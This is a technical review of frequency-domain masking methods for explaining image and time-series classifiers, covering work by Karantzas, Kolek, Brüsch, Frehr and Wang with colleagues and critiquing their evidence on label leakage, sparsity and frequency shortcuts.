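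Training on shifted images does not generally discourage a network from using high frequencies if the network can recognise a pattern wherever it appears. Shifting the signal 3, 1, 3, 1 by one sample gives 1, 3, 1, 3, and X(2), the coefficient at the highest frequency this signal can contain, changes from 4 to −4. A rule that relies on X(2) itself fails because the two values average to zero, but a rule that uses its square gets 16 both times. VGG11 can learn rules like the squared one because it has convolutions, non-linear steps and pooling, which summarises neighbouring responses and discards some information about position.

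Karantzas and colleagues stress that they developed the argument for a one-layer network, and they expect the effect to be more complicated in deep networks. Their measurement supports this, because the mask of the network trained on shifted images did not clearly move in either direction. In their follow-up, Basile and colleagues even cite work that links translational symmetry with a bias towards high frequencies.

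### How much the experiment can support

Unlike fixed bands, the method can find uneven patterns that nobody thought to test. The 2022 masks themselves are weaker evidence, mostly because of the experiment's size and design.

Karantzas and colleagues learned each mask on the 1,934 validation images and then measured masked accuracy on the same images. If the images were 224 pixels wide, a common size for these networks, each mask had 50,176 adjustable entries, or about 26 per image (about 13 if paired entries count as one). A mask with that many entries could keep frequencies that happen to preserve the loss on those images but not on others. The penalty limits this risk but doesn't remove it. Learning the mask on half of the validation images and scoring it on the other half would measure the problem directly.

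Five distinct classes are also easy to tell apart, so a network may need only a few clues. A network trained on a thousand classes has to distinguish similar breeds of dog and kinds of vehicle, and could need a much wider range of frequencies. Masks from networks trained on five classes can't show how large that difference is. The use of greyscale images is a smaller limitation, which rules out separate masks for different colours.

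Karantzas and colleagues trained both VGG11, a small and fairly old design, and an 18-layer ResNet. They say the two networks had comparable accuracy and gave qualitatively similar masks, but they show results only for VGG11. Basile and colleagues have since applied their revised method to ResNets and a vision transformer, so the general approach is not limited to VGG networks. However, their study concerns adversarial attacks and does not show whether scaling and rotation would move the masks of those networks in the same directions.

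The largest uncertainty is how much the masks vary by chance. Karantzas and colleagues state that they tested the stability of the mask procedure across runs and regard this as crucial to the reliability of their analysis, but they give no figures. Even if the procedure were perfectly stable, masks could differ because two VGG11 networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights may rely on somewhat different frequencies. Each row of the table describes only one network. Training several networks under each regime would show how much masks differ when the training images are the same, and only larger differences could count as effects of the augmentation.

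## Masks learned for a single input

Karantzas and colleagues also fitted masks to one photograph at a time. The sum in their objective then has a single term, and the mask describes how the network handled that photograph. They fitted a mask to every validation image that the ordinary VGG11 network classified correctly, and for each of these images they computed an adversarial version that the network misclassified.

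### Sparse masks and texture-like images

The single-image masks were very sparse. Photographs filtered through them became texture-like patterns that Karantzas and colleagues call unrecognisable, though they did not test this with viewers. The network still labelled them all correctly. For each mask, they built a binary complement, which is 1 wherever the learned entry is below 10⁻⁸ and 0 elsewhere. Photographs filtered through the complement remained easy to recognise, but the network labelled only about half of them correctly.

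| Input to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 100% |
| Original images through their own masks | 100% |
| Original images through the complements | 54.4% |
| Adversarial images | 0% |
| Adversarial images through the clean images' masks | 58.83% |

The scores for unfiltered images follow from how Karantzas and colleagues chose the images. The 100% score with the mask is also nearly guaranteed. If the photographs were 224 pixels wide, a symmetric mask has about 25,000 free weights, which only have to keep the loss on one image nearly the same. The score confirms that the optimisation worked, but we can learn little about the network from it.

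The sparsity is also partly due to the objective, because the penalty has far more weight relative to the loss on one image than to the summed loss on 1,934. A single-image mask would therefore be much sparser than a mask learned from all 1,934, even if the network used the same frequencies for every photograph.

Karantzas and colleagues connect the texture-like patterns with Geirhos and colleagues' earlier finding that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. The patterns' appearance is weak support for this, because any very sparse Fourier mask produces something similar. Each wave spans the whole image, so a few of them produce ripples across the frame. A single outline in one place needs many waves, aligned so that they reinforce each other there and cancel elsewhere. The network's correct classification of these patterns is better evidence, because it shows that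 the network can identify the class without a visible shape, although it may still use shape when the photograph is complete.

### Whether the network needs these frequencies

Accuracy fell to 54.4% without the masked frequencies, so the network still classified more than half of the images correctly. Karantzas and colleagues conclude from this drop that the frequencies are "not only sufficient but also necessary for the task", which is too strong. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since guessing among five classes succeeds 20% of the time. But even if the network guessed at random whenever the deletion removed what it relied on, it would have classified about 43% of the images correctly without guessing.

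The penalty makes this outcome likely, because it drops redundant frequencies from the mask and so leaves them in the complement.

For the other 45.6% of images, deleting the frequencies changed the answer, but the cause is uncertain. The masks probably contain many strong waves, because these preserve the loss with few mask entries. Deleting them would distort a photograph far more than deleting the same number of weak waves. A fair comparison would delete other frequencies with the same total power and count how many labels change.

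The cut-off of 10⁻⁸ is another reason the complement may differ a good deal from "everything the mask left out". Gradient-based optimisation with a penalty on absolute values often leaves unneeded weights close to zero but not exactly zero. The complement deletes a frequency whose weight is a millionth, even though the learned mask had in effect removed it too. The published formula also allows negative weights, and the complement keeps every frequency that has one, however large its magnitude.

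### Adversarial images through a clean image's mask

Filtering adversarial images through the masks of their clean originals raised accuracy from 0% to 58.83%, leaving about 41% of the images misclassified. In the March 2022 preprint, Karantzas and colleagues wrote that this filtering reversed the attack, "restoring the original performance of the network". The journal version, published that July, instead gives a success rate of approximately 60%, which is more accurate because it matches the paper's table.

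A mask learned for a single input can't serve as a defence against attacks, because fitting it requires the clean photograph and its correct label. A defender who had those would not need the network's answer.

Karantzas and colleagues offer it as an explanation, and see strong evidence that the attack mostly relies on frequencies absent from the mask. But a very sparse mask removes most of any perturbation that spreads over many frequencies. If a mask keeps 1% of the coefficients and the perturbation has equal power at every frequency, the mask removes 99% of the perturbation's power, even though the attack did not favour the frequencies outside the mask. A more direct test would add only the part of the perturbation outside the mask to the clean photograph and check whether it fools the network.

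### Whether the mask carries the label

Karantzas and colleagues noticed that masks for images of the same class looked alike, so they trained a linear classifier to predict an image's class from its mask alone. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the mask's entries for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. They trained it on 85% of a class-balanced set of masks and tested it on the rest. Test accuracy was 83.87%, compared with 16.42% when they shuffled the labels. They conclude that the essential frequencies are specific to each class.

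They also use the shuffled labels to argue that the masks are separable because of their geometry, not the classifier's power. Accuracy on the shuffled training masks was only 19.50%. But a linear classifier with more inputs than training examples can normally fit any labels. This one had 50,176 inputs, at a resolution of 224 × 224, and fewer than 1,500 training masks. The low training accuracy must therefore come from how they trained it. The 83.87% accuracy on the test masks does not depend on this argument, since the classifier had not seen those masks.

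So the masks do reveal the class, but it is harder to say why. The objective contains the correct label, so the class may have entered the mask during fitting. Researchers call this label leakage. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) studied it in *Don't be fooled*, for methods that score each input feature by its importance for a chosen class. In their example, a hospital note records that a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance of readmission, but an explanation that highlights the evidence for readmission could leave out "denies", and the remaining words would then suggest 80%.

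Jethani and colleagues proved that an explanation made with the true label can predict that label better than the complete input does, while an explanation made without choosing a class cannot do so on average. Using the network's predicted label instead of the true one removes the average advantage, but can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is for some inputs. They tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital notes. When given the true label, many of the methods selected a few features that scored higher than the full input. Some of the excess could come from errors in the scoring model, but methods that take all classes into account showed a much smaller excess.

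The objective used by Karantzas and colleagues prevents part of this, because making the correct class likelier does not improve a mask's score. But it constrains the mask's effect only on the image they fitted it to, and not on any other images, including the adversarial ones.

The choice of features in an explanation can also leak the label. Jethani and colleagues point to methods in which one model selects features and another learns to predict from the selection. The positions of the selected features can become a code for the label, such as a pixel in the top left corner for "cat" and one in the bottom right for "dog", whatever those pixels contain. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines a selector as free of label leakage if, given the values of the selected features, knowing that the selector chose them does not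 change the probability of any label.

VGG11 can't have learned such a code, because its weights were frozen before any mask existed. Retraining the network on masked images before scoring them would lose this advantage. It would address the network's lack of training on images made of a few waves, but the network could then learn to infer the class from the mask's shape, much as the linear classifier did.

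Several controls would help to separate the possible explanations:

- **Spectra without a network.** Classes can differ in their average spectra, and a mask tends to keep strong waves. One could train the same linear classifier on the photographs' amplitudes, or on masks that mark each photograph's strongest waves. If it also reached about 84%, the class-specific masks might owe more to the photographs than to VGG11.
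- **A wrong label.** Let y be the correct label and y′ a wrong one, and replace D in the objective with

$$D'(x)=\mathcal L(\Phi(\bar x),y')-\mathcal L(\Phi(x),y).$$

This is zero when the network gives the wrong label the same probability after filtering as it gave the right label before. If most wrong labels had equally sparse masks, sparse masks would show how easily a filter can change the network's prediction rather than which frequencies the network normally uses.

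- **A borrowed mask.** One could filter photographs of trucks through masks fitted to dogs and count how often the network answers "dog". A high count would mean that the mask brings the class with it, and would cast doubt on the recovery of the adversarial images as well.

Karantzas and colleagues report none of these. Changing the objective might also help. Jethani and colleagues recommend judging an explanation by how closely it reproduces all the network's class probabilities, which requires no label. In their comparison with predicted labels, such methods did better on average for the heart recordings and retinal photographs, but worse for the hospital notes.

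### Edges that a mask invents

An optimised mask can also preserve the network's answer by creating a pattern that was not in the photograph. This problem first appeared with pixel masks. Multiplying a uniform strip of sky with brightness 100 by a mask of 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 100, 100, 0, 0, which has an edge that the sky did not have. Fong and Vedaldi found that pixel masks without further constraints were very prone to such artefacts. The usual solution is to force masks to be smooth, but a smooth mask can't separate a fine pattern from irrelevant detail beside it.

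Fourier masks can invent edges too, even when all their weights lie between 0 and 1. For a row of N pixels, take the weights

$$M(u)=\tfrac12\bigl(1+\cos(2\pi us/N)\bigr).$$

The filtered row is the sum of the original at half strength and two copies at quarter strength, one shifted s pixels to the left and the other s pixels to the right. With N = 4 and s = 1, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, and the signal 4, 0, 0, 0 becomes 2, 1, 0, 1. A photograph with one sharp edge would have three after filtering. Each Fourier weight scales a wave that spans the whole image, so changing the weight to suit one part of the image also changes every other part.

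Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* by masking shearlets instead of waves. A shearlet is a small, elongated ripple with its own position, width and direction, so a few of them can represent part of an outline. Their method, ShearletX, multiplies each shearlet coefficient by a weight between 0 and 1 and fills the removed part with random noise. The optimisation keeps the probability of the class high while penalising the sum of the weights and the total brightness left in the image. The second penalty removes blurred areas that the classifier doesn't need.

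Their theorem states that masking an image's shearlet coefficients with bounded weights cannot create an edge at a position and in a direction where the original had none. The proof relies on how fast the coefficients shrink as the scale gets finer. In smooth parts of the image they shrink faster than any power of the scale, and at edges they shrink more slowly. Multiplying by a bounded weight can't slow the shrinking, so the smooth parts stay smooth.

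The theorem covers only continuous images, since a photograph made of pixels has a finest scale. The proof also assumes that the masked coefficients are exactly the shearlet coefficients of the filtered image, which is not true in general because the representation has many more coefficients than the image has pixels (49 times as many in the software Kolek and colleagues used). The conclusion may well still hold, but this step needs more argument. Their parallel theorem for wavelets (localised ripples without the shearlets' elongated shape) does not have this gap because its basis has no surplus coefficients.

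Kolek and colleagues explained a ResNet-18's answers on 500 ImageNet images and gave each explanation a hallucination score. The score is the number of edge pixels that appear in the explanation but not in the original image, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. Smooth pixel masks scored almost zero. ShearletX scored moderately higher on average, but its worst scores were far lower than those of unconstrained pixel masks. In one example, an unconstrained pixel mask produced an artificial barn on a photograph of a barn.

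Kolek and colleagues also divided the share of the class probability that each explanation retained by the share of the image's information that it retained. ShearletX scored higher than smooth pixel masks and wavelet masks under all three of their measures of information. But when they measured information by entropy, unconstrained pixel masks scored highest of all, even though these masks add edges that are not in the image. An explanation can evidently preserve the network's answer from very little information without showing what the network used in the photograph. This also applies to the sparse Fourier masks of Karantzas and colleagues, though Kolek and colleagues did not test Fourier masks. ShearletX is also slow, taking 54 seconds per image against 12 for a smooth pixel mask.

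### Sound and other time series

Single-input masks are easier to check on sound than on images, because researchers can build signals from known frequencies and know roughly which frequencies distinguish a man's voice from a woman's. People can also recognise little in the raw waveform of a spoken word, so an explanation by frequency is more useful for speech than for a photograph.

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) avoid optimisation altogether in *FreqRISE*. They draw thousands of random masks, filter the signal through each one and record the network's score for a chosen class c. The importance of each frequency is then a weighted average of the masks,

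$$\hat R_c=\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat y_c(M_n)\,M_n,$$

where N is the number of masks, $M_n$ is one of them and $\hat y_c(M_n)$ is the score it produced. This amounts to the average score over the masks that kept the frequency. Suppose a network gives 0.9 when frequency 1 is present and 0.1 when it is absent, and ignores frequency 2. If the masks keep each frequency half the time, frequency 1 gets 0.9 and frequency 2 gets 0.5. Irrelevant frequencies therefore don't end up at zero, and the maps need a cut-off to become readable. In exchange, the method requires only the network's outputs, and it has no sparsity penalty that would drop one of two redundant frequencies.

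Brüsch and colleagues compared it with methods that trace a network's output back to its input. Integrated gradients averages the output's sensitivity to each input value along a path from a reference signal to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of each layer, working back to the input. Both methods normally assign importance to moments in time. They can assign it to frequencies if the network is given an extra first layer, which Vielhaben and colleagues call a virtual inspection layer. This layer takes in the Fourier coefficients and performs the inverse transform, so the rest of the network receives the same signal and produces the same output, but the backward pass continues to the frequencies.

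The signal 3, 1, 3, 1 from the first section shows how importance that is spread over time can be concentrated in one frequency. Suppose a network's output is x(0) − x(1) + x(2) − x(3), which is 4. Each sample's share of the output is its value times its weight, so the shares over time are 3, −1, 3 and −1. Propagating these shares one more step, through the inverse transform, gives frequency 2 a share of 4 and every other frequency 0, because the output depends only on frequency 2.

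The first test of FreqRISE used sums of 10 to 50 waves, sorted into 16 classes by which of four frequencies they contained. With little noise in the training signals, FreqRISE, relevance propagation and integrated gradients all found the right frequencies at least 99% of the time. With strong noise, FreqRISE stayed at 100%, while relevance propagation fell to 63.8% and integrated gradients to 52.4%.

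The second test used AudioMNIST, a set of 30,000 recordings of 60 speakers saying the digits 0 to 9. Brüsch and colleagues deleted the most important 5% to 50% of frequencies in steps and measured the area under the curve of the true class's probability, which they call faithfulness. Lower is better. For identifying the digit, FreqRISE scored 0.119, relevance propagation 0.128 and integrated gradients 0.150. For the speaker's gender, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.226, 0.235 and 0.232. When they masked time and frequency together, FreqRISE's digit score improved to 0.076, but its gender score of 0.230 was the worst of the three methods.

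Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) returned to learned masks in *FLEXtime*. A set of band-pass filters splits the signal into bands, and the optimisation learns one weight between 0 and 1 for each band. It minimises

$$-\hat y_c\log \hat y_c^{M}+\lambda\max\!\Bigl(\frac{\|M\|_1}{L}-r,\;0\Bigr),$$

where $\hat y_c$ and $\hat y_c^{M}$ are the probabilities of the explained class before and after masking, L is the number of bands and r is a target of 0.05 or 0.10. The penalty disappears once the average weight falls to r, so beyond that point it no longer shrinks the weights of essential bands.

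FLEXtime also introduces FreqMask for comparison. FreqMask learns a weight for every Fourier coefficient, with a smoothness penalty, and comes closest to the image masks of Karantzas and colleagues. A one-second recording has Fourier coefficients only at whole numbers of cycles per second, so a tone of 125.5 cycles per second spreads over many of them, and deleting single coefficients can leave artefacts. FLEXtime's frequency bands avoid most of this problem and give the mask less freedom to steer the network. FLEXtime learns 128 weights for a spoken digit, compared with 4,001 for FreqMask.

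In this study, faithfulness is the average probability the network assigns to the true class when it receives only the most important 10% of frequencies. Higher scores are better here, whereas lower scores were better in the earlier measure, so the two are not comparable.

| Task | Random 10% | Integrated gradients | FreqRISE | FreqMask | FLEXtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 0.606 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.795 | 0.968 |
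| Spoken digit | 0.207 | 0.604 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.907 |
| Physical activity | 0.245 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.845 | 0.854 |
| Epileptic seizure | 0.819 | 0.937 | 0.933 | 0.861 | 0.928 |
| Heart rhythm | 0.811 | 0.715 | 0.862 | 0.888 | 0.868 |
| Sleep stage | 0.289 | 0.714 | 0.638 | 0.619 | 0.746 |

FLEXtime was the best or statistically level with the best on all six tasks. This means little for heart rhythms, where a random tenth of the spectrum already scores 0.811 (see the column for random frequencies), so no method had much to add. On digits, FLEXtime has a large lead over FreqMask, but part of it may come from tuning, since Brüsch and colleagues chose three settings for FLEXtime and one for FreqMask by maximising this same score on validation data.

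A test with known answers raises a more serious concern about masks on single coefficients. In artificial signals whose classes depended on four frequency regions, most of the frequencies FreqMask marked were correct (average precision 0.73), but it missed most of the relevant ones (average recall 0.22). FLEXtime's average precision was 0.86 and its average recall was 0.84. Each region contained 20 frequencies, and a network could probably detect a region from a few of them. A sparse mask would then drop the rest, as it may have done in the photographs that kept their labels without the masked frequencies.

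Brüsch and colleagues also ran a retention test on one explanation. For a recording of the digit 6, FLEXtime gave weight to high frequencies that the other methods had not clearly picked out. The network still classified the recording as a 6 when given only those frequencies.

In September 2026, Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues extended the approach in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*. Their method, XACT, computes the strength of each frequency at each moment, then learns a weight for every combination of frequency and time. The objective rewards sparsity and smoothness across both time and frequency, and an optional term discourages weight on parts of the signal with almost no energy. XACT works with both wavelets and short-time Fourier transforms, and Frehr and colleagues extended virtual inspection layers to wavelets to compare them with XACT.

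They tested it on artificial telephone keypad signals, in which two tones at one moment identify the key and up to four other tones serve as distractors. XACT's two highest-ranked entries were correct 97.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for FreqRISE and 83.6% for relevance propagation. The methods ranked differently on real recordings. Frehr and colleagues added the parts of a signal back in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the true class's probability, where higher is better. With short-time Fourier transforms, FreqRISE scored 0.950 on spoken digits and 0.923 on sleep stages, while XACT scored 0.916 and 0.717. XACT was ahead only when the network received the top 1% of entries.

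FreqRISE's high score on sleep stages is suspicious, as Frehr and colleagues themselves point out. The average probability of the true class quickly reached 0.95, although the network's accuracy on complete recordings was only 80%. When the network gets a recording wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 0.5, so the average could not have exceeded about 0.90 if the masks had corrected none of the errors. The masks must have turned some wrong answers into right ones, a pattern that Jethani and colleagues describe for explanations made with the true label. A mask that corrects the network's mistakes explains them poorly, but it still raises the faithfulness score.

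## Searching for the frequencies that decide each class

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Shunxin Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to assign a class, whatever else the image shows. (Shunxin Wang is not the Haohan Wang whose team split images at a single radius.) They built masks for whole classes instead of single images, and tested each mask on photographs of the other classes too.

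### Deleting one frequency at a time

The procedure starts with a trained network Φ and the images of one class, c. It deletes a single frequency from every image, in all colour channels, and records how much the network's loss rises. In symbols, the score of frequency (u, v) is

$$s_c(u,v)=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}\bigl[\mathcal L(\Phi(x_{-uv}),c)-\mathcal L(\Phi(x),c)\bigr],$$

where $X_c$ is the set of images and $x_{-uv}$ is the image x without that frequency. The 5% of frequencies with the highest scores make up the class's dominant frequency map, a binary mask with 1 at those frequencies and 0 everywhere else.

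The next step is to filter the whole test set through the map for one class, such as zebras. The true-positive rate is the share of zebra pictures that the network still labels "zebra", and the false-positive rate is the share of all other pictures that it labels "zebra".

A high true-positive rate means the frequencies pass the retention test, but this may be because the 5% of frequencies kept depict zebras well. That explanation fails if the network also answers "zebra" when given the same frequencies from pictures of trucks and frogs. The network must then be responding to something that these pictures share with zebras after filtering. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues therefore count a class as a shortcut class when its true-positive and false-positive rates are both high.

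The criterion can fail because a network might classify any badly degraded picture as a zebra. The true-positive and false-positive rates would then both be 1.0, and we would learn nothing about zebras from the map. Evidence of a shortcut is convincing only if the true-positive rate is well above the false-positive rate and the mask causes more false positives than random masks of the same size.

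### Which band a network learns first

Before turning to photographs, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues tested whether networks always learn low image frequencies first. They divided the spectrum of 32-by-32 images into four bands and built four datasets, each with a different special band. Every dataset had four classes:

- Class 0 had frequencies from the three ordinary bands, plus a fixed pattern of eight frequencies along the diagonal.
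- Class 1 had frequencies from the same three bands but lacked the pattern.
- Class 2 had frequencies from all four bands.
- Class 3 had frequencies from the special band only.

They trained an 18-layer ResNet on each dataset and measured the F₁-score, which combines precision and recall, during the first 500 training steps. Class 3 generally scored highest early on in all four datasets, whether its band was the lowest or the highest, and class 0 came next. AlexNet, VGG16 and a smaller ResNet also learned class 3 first. Networks therefore do not always learn the classes with low image frequencies first, which fits He and colleagues' argument that the order depends on the data.

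The result shows less clearly which frequencies the networks used. When the special band is the highest one, class 3 is the only class whose images lack low frequencies, so a network could recognise class 3 by that absence without learning anything about high frequencies.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues also removed two of the four bands from the test images. In two of the datasets, accuracy on class 2 changed by only one percentage point, down in one and up in the other. They take this as evidence of a shortcut, because class 2 contains all four bands and the network classified it about as well with two. But the task requires only two bands, since the special band together with any other band identifies class 2. Classes 0 and 1 lack the special band, and class 3 contains only that band.

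### Zebras and container ships

For photographs, they used ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They first compared the classes' average spectra. With $E_c(u,v)$ for the mean amplitude of class c at a frequency, their measure is

$$\mathrm{ADCS}^{c}(u,v)=\sum_{c'\neq c}\operatorname{sign}\bigl(E_c(u,v)-E_{c'}(u,v)\bigr).$$

A class's score at a given frequency runs from −9, where every other class is stronger, to 9, where every other class is weaker. Zebras were strong at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds were weak almost everywhere. The network also learned to recognise these two classes early. Over the first 1,200 training steps, zebras generally had the highest precision and hummingbirds the highest recall on low-pass and high-pass test images.

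The maps gave a different list of classes. For the ordinary ResNet-18, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues identified shortcuts for zebras and container ships, but not for hummingbirds, whose rates were 0.40 and 0.02. In their supplement, they warn against using the spectra to predict which class a network will learn first.

The table gives the true-positive rate and then the false-positive rate for three classes. Each network was tested with its own maps. AutoAugment and AugMix train on transformed images, and the stylised version trains on images with replaced textures.

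| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.19 | 0.80 / 0.04 |
| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 0.26 / 0.01 | 0.18 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.01 |
| ResNet-18, AugMix | 0.16 / 0.01 | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.34 / 0.03 |
| ResNet-18, stylised | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.04 |
| VGG16 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.66 / 0.04 |

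The zebra result is strong in one respect: 5% of the frequencies was enough for the network to label 80% of the zebras correctly. The false-positive rate is weak evidence, because the network labelled 12% of the other pictures "zebra" and random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. For Siamese cats, 5% of the frequencies was also enough for 80% of the pictures, but they don't count as a shortcut class here because the false-positive rate was only 4%.

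The list also depends on the size of the map. With the top 1% of frequencies instead of 5%, the ordinary ResNet-18 scores 0.84 and 0.11 on Siamese cats, close to the zebra's rates at 5%. The zebra's true-positive rate drops to 0.38.

Augmentation and network size changed which classes had shortcuts, but neither reliably removed them. AutoAugment came closest to doing so, with low rates for all three classes. AugMix weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. Training on stylised images, which should discourage reliance on texture, produced the strongest case in the table. With the cat map, the network assigned the label "Siamese cat" to 98% of the cats and 55% of everything else. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues believe this is a shortcut based on shape, but it could also be the label the network defaults to when images have little texture.

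### Whether maps transfer to a vision transformer

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, ViT-B, on ImageNet-10 and tested it with the maps from the stylised ResNet-18. With the cat map, it had a true-positive rate of 0.82 and a false-positive rate of 0.22. With the container ship map, the rates were 0.92 and 0.25. They conclude that networks of different designs can exploit the same shortcuts.

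The cat result supports this, but the container ship result doesn't. The stylised ResNet-18 recognised only 6% of the ships with its own map, so the map contained no shortcut that could transfer from this network to another. ViT-B may simply be better at recognising objects from few frequencies. It also recognised 72% of the golden retrievers and 60% of the trailer trucks using the maps for those classes, with false-positive rates of 6% and 3%.

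### Horses, cats and fishing vessels

A shortcut should fail on new pictures that lack the feature it depends on, and appear to work on those that have it. To test this, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues built ImageNet-SCT, an out-of-distribution test with ten classes of 70 pictures each, in seven styles including cartoons, sketches, sculptures and toys. Each class corresponds to a class in ImageNet-10. Horses replace zebras, which keeps the shape but removes the stripes. Tabby cats replace Siamese cats, which keeps the shape, and fishing vessels replace container ships, which keeps a similar texture.

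The ordinary ResNet-18's average true-positive rate fell from 0.92 on ImageNet-10 to 0.37 on the new set. The rate was 0.03 for horses, or two pictures out of 70, and 0.43 for fishing vessels, which is above the average. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues conclude that a shortcut missing from the new pictures harms generalisation, and that one present in them gives a false impression of generalisation.

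The zebra shortcut may not explain the low scores on horses. All six networks scored between 0 and 0.06, but only the ordinary ResNet-18 had an identified zebra shortcut. If the shortcut caused the failure, the networks without it should have done better. A simpler explanation is that the test counts "zebra" as the correct answer for a horse. Nothing in ImageNet-10 teaches a network that a zebra without stripes is still a zebra, and the dataset includes another large four-legged animal, the ox. A person would also use stripes to tell a zebra from a horse.

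Fishing vessels scored above the average in five of the six networks. The exception was the network trained with AutoAugment, whose container ship shortcut was also weak. This fits the account, but the highest score, 0.64, does not, because it came from the stylised network, whose map for container ships barely worked.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues describe tabby cats as above average, but five of the six networks scored below their own averages on this class. The sixth, the stylised ResNet-18, has a printed score of 0.4914 against an average of 0.4871, but no number of correct answers out of 70 gives 0.4914. The printed average is correct only if the score is 0.4714, or 33 correct answers, so the 9 is probably a misprint for a 7, which would put this network below its average too.

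The ordinary ResNet-18 scored highest on fire trucks, at 0.61, although Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues had found no shortcut for the corresponding class. They present this as an example of real generalisation. The results on the new set show that these networks perform poorly on unfamiliar styles, but they are weak evidence that the shortcuts determine which classes the networks do worst on.

### A hierarchical search

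Deleting frequencies one at a time is slow because every class needs its own run over the whole spectrum, and it can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) instead uses a random search that works from coarse blocks of the spectrum to fine ones.

For ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide, the first stage divides the spectrum into 16 patches of 56 by 56 frequencies. The search draws random subsets that each contain 60% of the patches, filters a sample of training images through each subset, and records the network's loss for every class. One pass over the images therefore scores a subset for all 1,000 classes. For each class, the subsets with the lowest loss go on to the next stage.

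The second stage selects 60% of the smaller, 28-by-28 patches within one of the surviving subsets. Four more stages use patches measuring 14, 8, 4 and 2 frequencies a side. Since each stage keeps 60% of what remained, the final masks contain about 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, of the spectrum. The best mask for each class becomes that class's dominant frequency map. Shifted, overlapping patches reduce the effect of where the patch borders fall.

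The search covers only a tiny part of the possible subsets. Without counting the shifted patches, there are about 8,000 ways to choose 10 of the 16 patches in the first stage, and more than 60 billion ways to choose 24 of the 40 smaller patches inside them in the second. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio tried 500 subsets in each of these two stages and 5,500 across all six stages. They chose these numbers by checking when further samples stopped lowering the loss much.

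On ImageNet-1k, the standard dataset of 1,000 classes, the search took 220 hours with a ResNet-18 and one A40 graphics processor. The older method would have taken an estimated 8,500 hours, or 354 days. This estimate scales up the time from the ten-class experiment, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of classes.

Five repeated searches on CIFAR-10 reached similar losses but produced different masks. For instance, filtered pictures of aeroplanes showed stripes in different directions. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio conclude that a shortcut does not consist of one fixed set of frequencies, and that different sets can produce similar visual patterns. A dominant frequency map from this search is therefore one set that works, and others may too.

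### Shortcuts that single deletions missed

On ImageNet-10, the search found small sufficient sets for several classes where the older method found almost nothing. The table gives the true-positive rates for ResNet-18.

| Class | Hierarchical search | Single-frequency deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Ox | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Tailed frog | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Container ship | 0.76 | 0.54 |
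| Siamese cat | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Zebra | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio attribute the improvement to testing frequencies together. That is probably part of the reason, but the comparison also favours the new method, which chooses masks that keep the loss low when all other frequencies are removed. The true-positive rate measures nearly the same thing. The older method chooses frequencies by how much damage deleting each one does, so it is not optimised for a test of retention. The random search can also miss good masks, since single deletions had already found a better one for zebra.

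The 2025 paper also drops the false-positive rate and counts a class as a shortcut class if its true-positive rate on filtered images exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate alone cannot distinguish a mask that works because the network recognises the class from few frequencies from one that pushes almost any image towards that class. This is a form of the label leakage found in single-image masks, because the correct label determines which mask is applied to each test image.

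Some of the results look like leakage. On ImageNet-SCT, ResNet-18 labelled 27% of the unfiltered tabby cats correctly, and 89% after the search's cat mask removed about 95% of the frequencies. For tree frogs, the rate rose from 40% to 87%. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio take the high scores on filtered pictures as proof that the shortcuts are present in the ImageNet-SCT pictures. If so, it is odd that the network made so little use of them in the unfiltered pictures. Filtering pictures from the other nine classes through the cat mask would show how much of the 89% comes from the mask itself. In the 2023 experiments, filtering with the stylised network's cat map made it label 74% of the ImageNet-SCT pictures from other classes as cats.

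### How common shortcuts are on ImageNet

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio applied the search to four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes: two ResNets, a vision transformer (ViT-B), and a compact transformer with convolutional layers (CCT). The table shows how many classes had a true-positive rate above each threshold when the network received about 5% of the spectrum.

| Network | Above 0.1 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.9 |
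|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Strong shortcuts are rare among those this search can find. The counts rise steeply with the size of the mask, and with 22% of the spectrum, ResNet-18 has 642 classes above 0.5. But at that size the filtered pictures look much like the originals, so a network that recognises them is hardly taking a shortcut.

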